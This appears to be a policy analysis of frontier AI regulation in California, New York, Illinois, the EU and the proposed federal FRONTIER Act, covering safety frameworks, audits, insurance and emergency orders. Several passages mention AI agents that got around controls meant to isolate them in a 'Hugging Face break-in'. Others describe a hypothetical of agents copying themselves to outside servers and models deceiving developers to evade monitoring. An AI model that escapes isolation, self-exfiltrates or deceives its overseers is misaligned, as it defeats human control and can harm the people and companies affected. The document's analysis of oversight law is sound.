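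Fathom replies that the government should license competing verifiers, which can keep improving their methods, rather than write a single testing method into law. This makes the test easier to update, but a certificate still describes the model only as it was on the day of the audit. A better safeguard is to end the developer's legal protection when it changes the model or learns of a serious new weakness.

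While tests remain this unreliable, passing one should count only as evidence in a lawsuit. A jury can give a thorough, recent audit a lot of weight and a superficial one very little, but a safe harbor treats them alike. The drawback is that careful developers cannot know in advance how a jury will see their audit. A presumption in the developer's favor would be reasonable for a specific risk that auditors can measure well.

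### What legislatures have done

California moved from the strongest protection to the weakest in under eighteen months. SB 813 stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different type of legal protection. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026, along with a bill creating a registry of AI auditors.

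The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire one. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

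Delaying the criteria until 2028 makes sense, because there is not yet much of an auditing profession to regulate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes industry groups that called the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The groups said this to oppose the auditor registry, but it is also a good argument against giving certificates much legal force.

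Connecticut also treats a verifier's approval as evidence, but with stricter conditions. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot program that starts in October 2027, allows up to five verifiers and ends in March 2031. A defendant in a private injury suit can show the court that a verifier approved its model, but only if the verifier's approved scope covered the type of harm at issue. The defendant cannot use this evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The evidence is also inadmissible in enforcement cases brought by the state. The bill became law as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

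Other states have considered stronger protection. Ohio's House Bill 628 would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm from verified AI, according to a summary from the Ohio Legislature. The bill went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50.

Illinois's SB 3444 would go further and block claims over catastrophes without requiring any test. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. On May 22, the Illinois Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

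The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier when a catastrophic risk materializes in a model it assessed, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Without such protection, one disaster could bankrupt a small verifier, so few might apply for a license. But the threat of a lawsuit would also discourage lenient assessments, so removing most of that threat would require the government to supervise verifiers more closely. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no similar protection for developers.

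### What insurers need to know

Where victims can still sue, insurance can pay them more than the defendant could afford and can also encourage caution. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that an insurer can charge careless companies more, and that a premium due this year may influence managers more than a lawsuit that might come later. They add that this depends on insurers' ability to monitor their customers, which some researchers think is overstated.

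To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen, how large they are and whether many could happen at once. For AI, the risk of many losses at once may be the biggest problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects about 10 claims, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely have to pay more than $20 million.

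Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single flaw hits them all. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the flaw hits, the insurer owes $1 billion and must have that money available.

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer holds for a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
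| Yearly cost of holding it, at 10% | $2 million | $100 million |
| Premium per business | $12,000 | $110,000 |

The shared flaw makes the premium about nine times as high, although the average loss is the same. Better tests could help insurers estimate the 1%, but they would not make the losses independent. An insurer could limit the problem by covering businesses that use different models, or by capping what it pays for any one flaw.

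Insurers have responded to AI both by excluding it and by selling special policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. An insurer that adopts them can refuse a claim that it might otherwise have had to pay. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers. These special policies mainly suit businesses with ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice.

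Frontier developers have a much larger gap between their insurance and the damage they could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and extended it in 2024 for another 40 years.

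The act now provides money for victims in two layers. The owner of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the extra cost, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a small surcharge. With more than 90 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The nuclear industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims. After a serious release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

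No very large accident has occurred under this system. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the second layer of coverage has never been used.

The shared second layer is the most attractive part for AI because it would make far more money available than one developer's insurance and give each developer a financial reason to care whether its rivals were safe. But there are only a few frontier developers. If six developers owed $158 million each, they would raise less than $1 billion. Raising $15 billion would take $2.5 billion from each, which the richest could probably afford but a smaller company might not.

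Losses are also harder to trace to an AI accident than to a reactor accident. A reactor accident happens at a known place, and investigators can measure the radiation. An AI agent can damage computers in dozens of countries without anyone knowing which model it ran on. A fund can pay victims without proof of carelessness, but it still has to decide whose losses qualify.

The cap on liability is the part of nuclear liability law least worth copying. In a $100 billion disaster, a $16 billion cap would leave victims dependent on Congress for the other $84 billion, and a developer would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. Reactor owners have the same weak incentive, but they need a federal license to operate, and government inspectors work at every nuclear plant. No US law requires a license to train or release a frontier model, so a cap would weaken the threat of lawsuits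 without a comparable control to replace it.

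## State and European laws that make developers' safety plans binding

California, New York and Illinois legally require the largest developers of frontier models to follow their own safety frameworks, though no American state licenses the models. The European Union has a similar law that gives the authorities stronger powers. All four laws require a developer to write a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to a public body. The authorities can seek a penalty if a developer does not comply.

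Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can break into more than 50 of 100 simulated networks until it has added working safeguards. Without a law making the framework binding, a developer that broke this promise might face little more than embarrassment. In California, the attorney general can now sue over the broken promise. But he cannot sue on the grounds that the limit of 50 was too high, because the state laws list the subjects a framework must cover and leave most of the content to the developer.

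The approach is spreading, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise groups the three state laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

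### What California's SB 53 requires

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a policy framework instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

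The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need less than two weeks to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

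A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

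| What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Before release or at the same time |
| Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
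| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Describing an approach can require very little. For example, a developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

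The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrower than it looks, because the incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but it is unclear whether it would qualify as an incident that must be reported. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents did not deceive it, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

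Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process. They also made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not require them.

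### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report evidence of a violation or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or the employee's own superiors. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

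Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. They must update the employee every month on their response, and share employees' reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face attack had used such a channel, the board would also have seen their warning, though perhaps not until after the attack.

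These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, though contractors may do some of the testing.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a common regulatory model for the states. Developers therefore don't have to write three different frameworks, although the three laws differ in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

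| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration on January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits on January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
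| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's version was originally much tougher. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the text the legislature passed in June 2025 for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original provisions before they took effect and replaced them with a version of California's.

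New York kept one advantage, a specialist office that can write rules. The office may require developers to report or publish more information, such as what they learned after an incident, without new legislation. Large developers will fund the office, so it won't depend entirely on the state budget. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, or be fined $1,000 a day. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, since the act does not let the office refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

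The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, a check that California dropped. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site.

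The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general can ask to see the report, but the act lets the developer redact that copy too. An Illinois developer might redact an audit as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, on the ground that the evidence is a trade secret, but it would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction.

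The audit is also limited in scope. It covers the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The act does not require an assessment of whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to US securities law, under which a company may sell risky shares as long as it describes the risks honestly. The comparison is imperfect because buyers of risky shares mainly risk their own money, while a dangerous model can harm people who are not the developer's customers.

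### "Trust but verify" in practice

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which Newsom's expert group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

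California currently relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Its law gives no office the job of inspecting developers or repeating their tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will have auditors in 2028, while California's verifiers under SB 813 are optional.

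Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape how well the law works:

- **Which companies it covers.** By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions. A threshold based on training is simple, and a company can usually tell in advance whether it will cross it. But a model can gain a lot of ability from extra computing power during use, which the threshold does not count. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition that is too broad would burden relatively harmless models.
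- **How detailed a framework must be.** California asks developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. Courts may have to decide how much difference these words make.
- **How to sort incident reports.** California's form needs only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A company can fill that in quickly, but an engineer would need to know much more to prevent a repeat. Members of the public can send reports too, and the office will have to separate serious ones from complaints about ordinary chatbot errors.

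The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, which takes staff who understand frontier models. One of the Carnegie report's contributors, Michael Chen, has since joined the office. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California expert group and now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates. Their involvement makes the report unusually well informed about the law, but they are not neutral judges of it. The report concedes that further measures should follow SB 53. It recommends that California build up independent testing, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

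### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act goes further by letting officials decide that a developer's precautions are inadequate. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models below the threshold.

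Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The duty to reduce risk is the main difference from California, where a developer can comply by following a weak plan. A European developer that does so may still be breaking the law.

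The act states its duties briefly and in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to explain how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

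Under the Code, signatories must divide each systemic risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities and state which level of risk they consider acceptable. They may proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. Developers write the criteria themselves, as they do in California, but signatories must send their unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The European public may get only a summary, while Californians can read a developer's framework with the secrets removed.

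The Code also gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code's definition of an incident, unlike California's, covers harm far below $1 billion.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model, or appoint experts to test it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. With these powers, the European system has all five parts of an enforceable rule, although the trigger is still vague.

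For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the same company takes in every half hour or less. If releasing a model a month early would bring in $50 million, a single California penalty would not be enough to make the company wait.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2, 2026, and European investigations are slow. In December 2023, it opened a case against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a first fine under the AI Act's rules for these models would come in 2028, two or three generations of models from now. The Commission can ask for information or changes much sooner.

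The EU has also postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not cover the general-purpose models behind these systems, so frontier developers gained no extra time for their systemic-risk duties.

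A larger gap is that the act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess risks throughout development, but an unreleased research model like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face may still fall outside the act.

### Broken promises under consumer protection law

Authorities can sometimes hold a developer to its safety plan without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned deceptive business practices in the United States since 1938. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

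Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous hacking abilities before release, then skips the test to meet a deadline. A business that bought the model partly for its safety has received less than the developer promised. The FTC could act even if no one had been hacked.

The FTC is investigating two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic acknowledged that the investigation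 could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models. An investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

Even if the FTC proved deception, it usually could not fine a company for a first offense. It would typically obtain a 20-year order and could seek large penalties if the company broke it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. A similar order could require an AI developer to run specific tests and undergo outside audits for much longer than any current framework is likely to last.

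This approach reaches only what a company has promised, so a developer can protect itself by promising less or by using phrases too vague to be false, such as "we take safety seriously". SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds and the results of their risk assessments. The FTC or a state attorney general can then compare each specific statement with the company's conduct. California makes a similar comparison under state law in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

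### Whether a developer can comply by writing a weak plan

The most serious criticism of the state laws is that they punish broken promises, so a developer can avoid penalties by promising very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that regrets a commitment can also replace it by publishing a new policy.

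For example, two hypothetical developers each have a model that broke into 55 of 100 simulated networks, and both want to release their models without further safeguards.

| | Precise framework | Vague framework |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | No release above 50 until an outside team has tested the safeguards | "Appropriate measures" if cyber risks become significant |
| Release without further safeguards | Breaks the law | Probably lawful |
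| Maximum penalty in California | $1 million | Nothing |
| A lawful way to release it anyway | Change 50 to 60 and publish a justification within 30 days | None needed |

The models are equally dangerous, but only the company with the more careful plan faces a penalty. If other developers notice this, they have a reason to make their own plans vaguer. The 30-day rule makes the problem worse, because it seems to let a company change its framework, release the model the next day and wait up to a month after the change to tell the public about it.

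A company that writes its own safety framework can clarify what it meant after someone accuses it of breaking the framework. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

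Some pressures discourage developers from weakening their plans. Customers, insurers and investors can compare published frameworks, and a victim could more easily prove negligence if a developer's plan was much weaker than its rivals'. The leading developers also had frameworks before SB 53 and would find it awkward to explain publicly why they were abandoning them. These pressures are weakest for a company that trails its competitors and has less of a reputation for safety to lose.

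Singer, Ziosi and colleagues would answer that the first law does not have to be strict, because its purpose is to produce the evidence that later laws need. This approach has had some success in the United States, where Congress in 1986 required factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although some of the drop may reflect changes in how factories estimated releases.

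Factories, however, had to report the same chemicals in pounds, so anyone could rank the factories. AI developers choose their own tests, scaffolds and thresholds, which makes it hard to tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. California also keeps incident reports and internal risk assessments out of public records. Its annual summaries of incidents, due to begin in January 2027, will combine the cases and leave out company names. Officials may send individual reports to the legislature but do not have to.

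The evidence argument therefore justifies starting with disclosure, but only if the disclosures are comparable. New York can do the most to make them comparable without a new law. From January, its office could consider requiring every large developer to report test scores in a common form, with the scaffold, computing budget and margin of error. California's legislature could require measurable thresholds and make developers publish changes before relying on them. Both steps would make weak plans easier to recognize without requiring either state to decide how much risk is acceptable.

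Even with better disclosure, the states would have little power to act in an emergency. If a developer told California that a model already in use could cause a catastrophe, SB 53 would not let any official order the model's withdrawal. The attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order under an older law, as he has done in the Hugging Face case, and the model could stay in use while the judge decided.

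## How the proposed US FRONTIER Act would turn a finding of danger into an order

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill before Congress (H.R. 9925), would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary could then order a dangerous model off the market, which no state official can do. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026.

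The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs are private assessors that would check the largest developers.

### Three tiers of developer

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
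| Large frontier developer | Those that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year to check that they follow the framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Those that also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

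The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

A developer moves up a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending figure. A startup that had spent $12 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not even have to publish a safety framework. This is a design mistake, because a company's AI spending is a better guide to how dangerous its models could be than its revenue is. Emergency orders could still apply to a developer in any tier.

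The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This protects smaller companies from a regulator that keeps expanding the law's coverage. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. If a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with a tenth as many in a few years, the equally dangerous new model would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

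### How much risk is acceptable

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The main differences concern weapons. The bill adds cyber weapons and covers any help that is not publicly available, whereas California's law covers only expert-level help.

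The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report more incidents than California does, because any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of learning about it.

IVOs would judge developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

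Suppose people expect a model to bring $30 billion in benefits but fear it could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If one IVO puts the chance of that catastrophe at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model is acceptable. If another puts it at 5%, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model is unacceptable. Current tests cannot show which estimate is right. If the expected benefits were $100 billion, the model would be acceptable on either estimate, because the definition allows more danger from more useful models.

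The definition could also excuse a developer that skipped a cheap precaution. A $20 million safeguard that cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. A court using Learned Hand's formula would call a developer negligent for leaving it out, but the bill wouldn't require it because the model already passes at 1%. Congress could fix this by also requiring any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

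### What a license would mean

An organization applying to become an IVO would send the under secretary a plan describing its proposed benchmarks and methods. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

Each IVO would therefore choose its own tests. Two IVOs could test the same model with different scaffolds and computing budgets, reach opposite conclusions and both keep their licenses. Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, welcomes the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers. An advantage of varied tests is that a developer cannot train its model to pass a test it has not seen. But the developer would also choose which IVO to hire, and might prefer one with easier tests.

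Under the bill, the Commerce Department could introduce a common test without further legislation. The under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could specify the scaffold, the computing budget and the margin of error. The secretary may also publish test methods, and would then have to apply them before formally finding that a model is dangerous. CAISI, the department's AI testing office, could write them. But the bill does not require the minimum requirements or the test methods to be that specific.

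An IVO would have much better access than METR had at Anthropic, because the developer would have to show it unredacted records and let it speak to staff. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not remove bad news first. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix. The IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put its concerns in writing.

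After each IVO report, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer must pass that opinion on to the under secretary. But the bill's list of punishable violations covers refusing access, missing reports and misleading statements, not rejecting the IVO's advice or falling below the acceptable level, so the developer has less reason to act on the advice. The under secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Unless those rules are strong, a developer could be told twice a year that its safeguards were inadequate and carry on, as long as the danger was not imminent.

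### From a warning to an order

Suppose an IVO reads the logs of an unreleased research model at a very large developer and discovers that agents have been copying themselves to outside servers. Its tests suggest that the agents could destroy data at thousands of companies, and it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Day counts in the table start when the secretary serves the first order.

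| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of the IVO's conclusion | The IVO has to refer the matter to the secretary |
| Day 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| Day 10 | The developer's last chance to apply for an expedited hearing |
| Day 40 | The secretary's deadline for holding the hearing and deciding, if the developer applied on day 10 |
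| Day 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after the final order | The final order lapses unless the secretary makes a fresh finding and renews it |

The secretary may also act without a referral. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order need not shut the model down completely, and in this case the secretary could let the developer keep studying it on computers with no internet connection. An order normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

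A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgment, but a final order must rest on a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and bears the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it.

The bill does not define adequate evidence. If the evidence must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not without the order, the secretary could almost never meet the standard, even though a 5% chance of catastrophe would be alarming. A lower standard makes more sense for a 45-day pause, which does limited damage if the alarm is false. But the secretary can renew a final order any number of times, so a series of 90-day orders could become a ban. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, but not a new test by a different team. The under secretary could ask for such a test,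 and the bill should require one for a long restriction.

The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, decides the case, so the hearing is not independent either. Until there is a final order, the developer can go to court only to argue that the law is unconstitutional, so it could wait up to 45 days before a judge looks at the evidence. It can shorten the wait by applying for a hearing on the first day, because the provisional order then lapses by about day 38.

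The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Judges could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently. This limited review suits a technical decision that judges are poorly placed to make, provided the Commerce Department has the experts to make it well.

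Violating an emergency order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue might be able to afford that, since it takes in about $55 million a day. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs others to. The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting, audit and verification duties is $1 million a day, while an unregistered large developer would owe $10,000 a day.

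### The meaning of "imminent" and the secretary's discretion

On paper, the emergency power has every part of an enforceable rule, including an appeal, but its trigger is the weakest part. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the chance has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. Several current models might meet that test, and a developer's published warnings would be evidence that its model does. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster is close, because otherwise the word would add nothing. A court would have to choose between these readings, probably during an emergency.

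The secretary could also do nothing, because the bill requires an IVO to refer an imminent danger but provides only that the secretary "may" issue an order. The secretary would have no deadline for answering the referral and no duty to explain a refusal. State attorneys general who sign up to receive referrals would at least learn of the warning, but they could not request or enforce an emergency order under the bill. They might ask a court for help under state nuisance law.

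Giving the decision to the Commerce Department creates a conflict of interest, since the department's purpose is to promote American business. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar conflict until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote air travel after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. Under the bill, the secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. A secretary could protect a favored company by ignoring a referral, or hurt its rival by issuing an order on weak evidence.

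The bill does more to address the second danger. The secretary must send Congress every order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not bypass the hearing by pressing a company in private. To address the first danger, Congress could require a written answer to each referral within a few days.

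### Which state laws would survive

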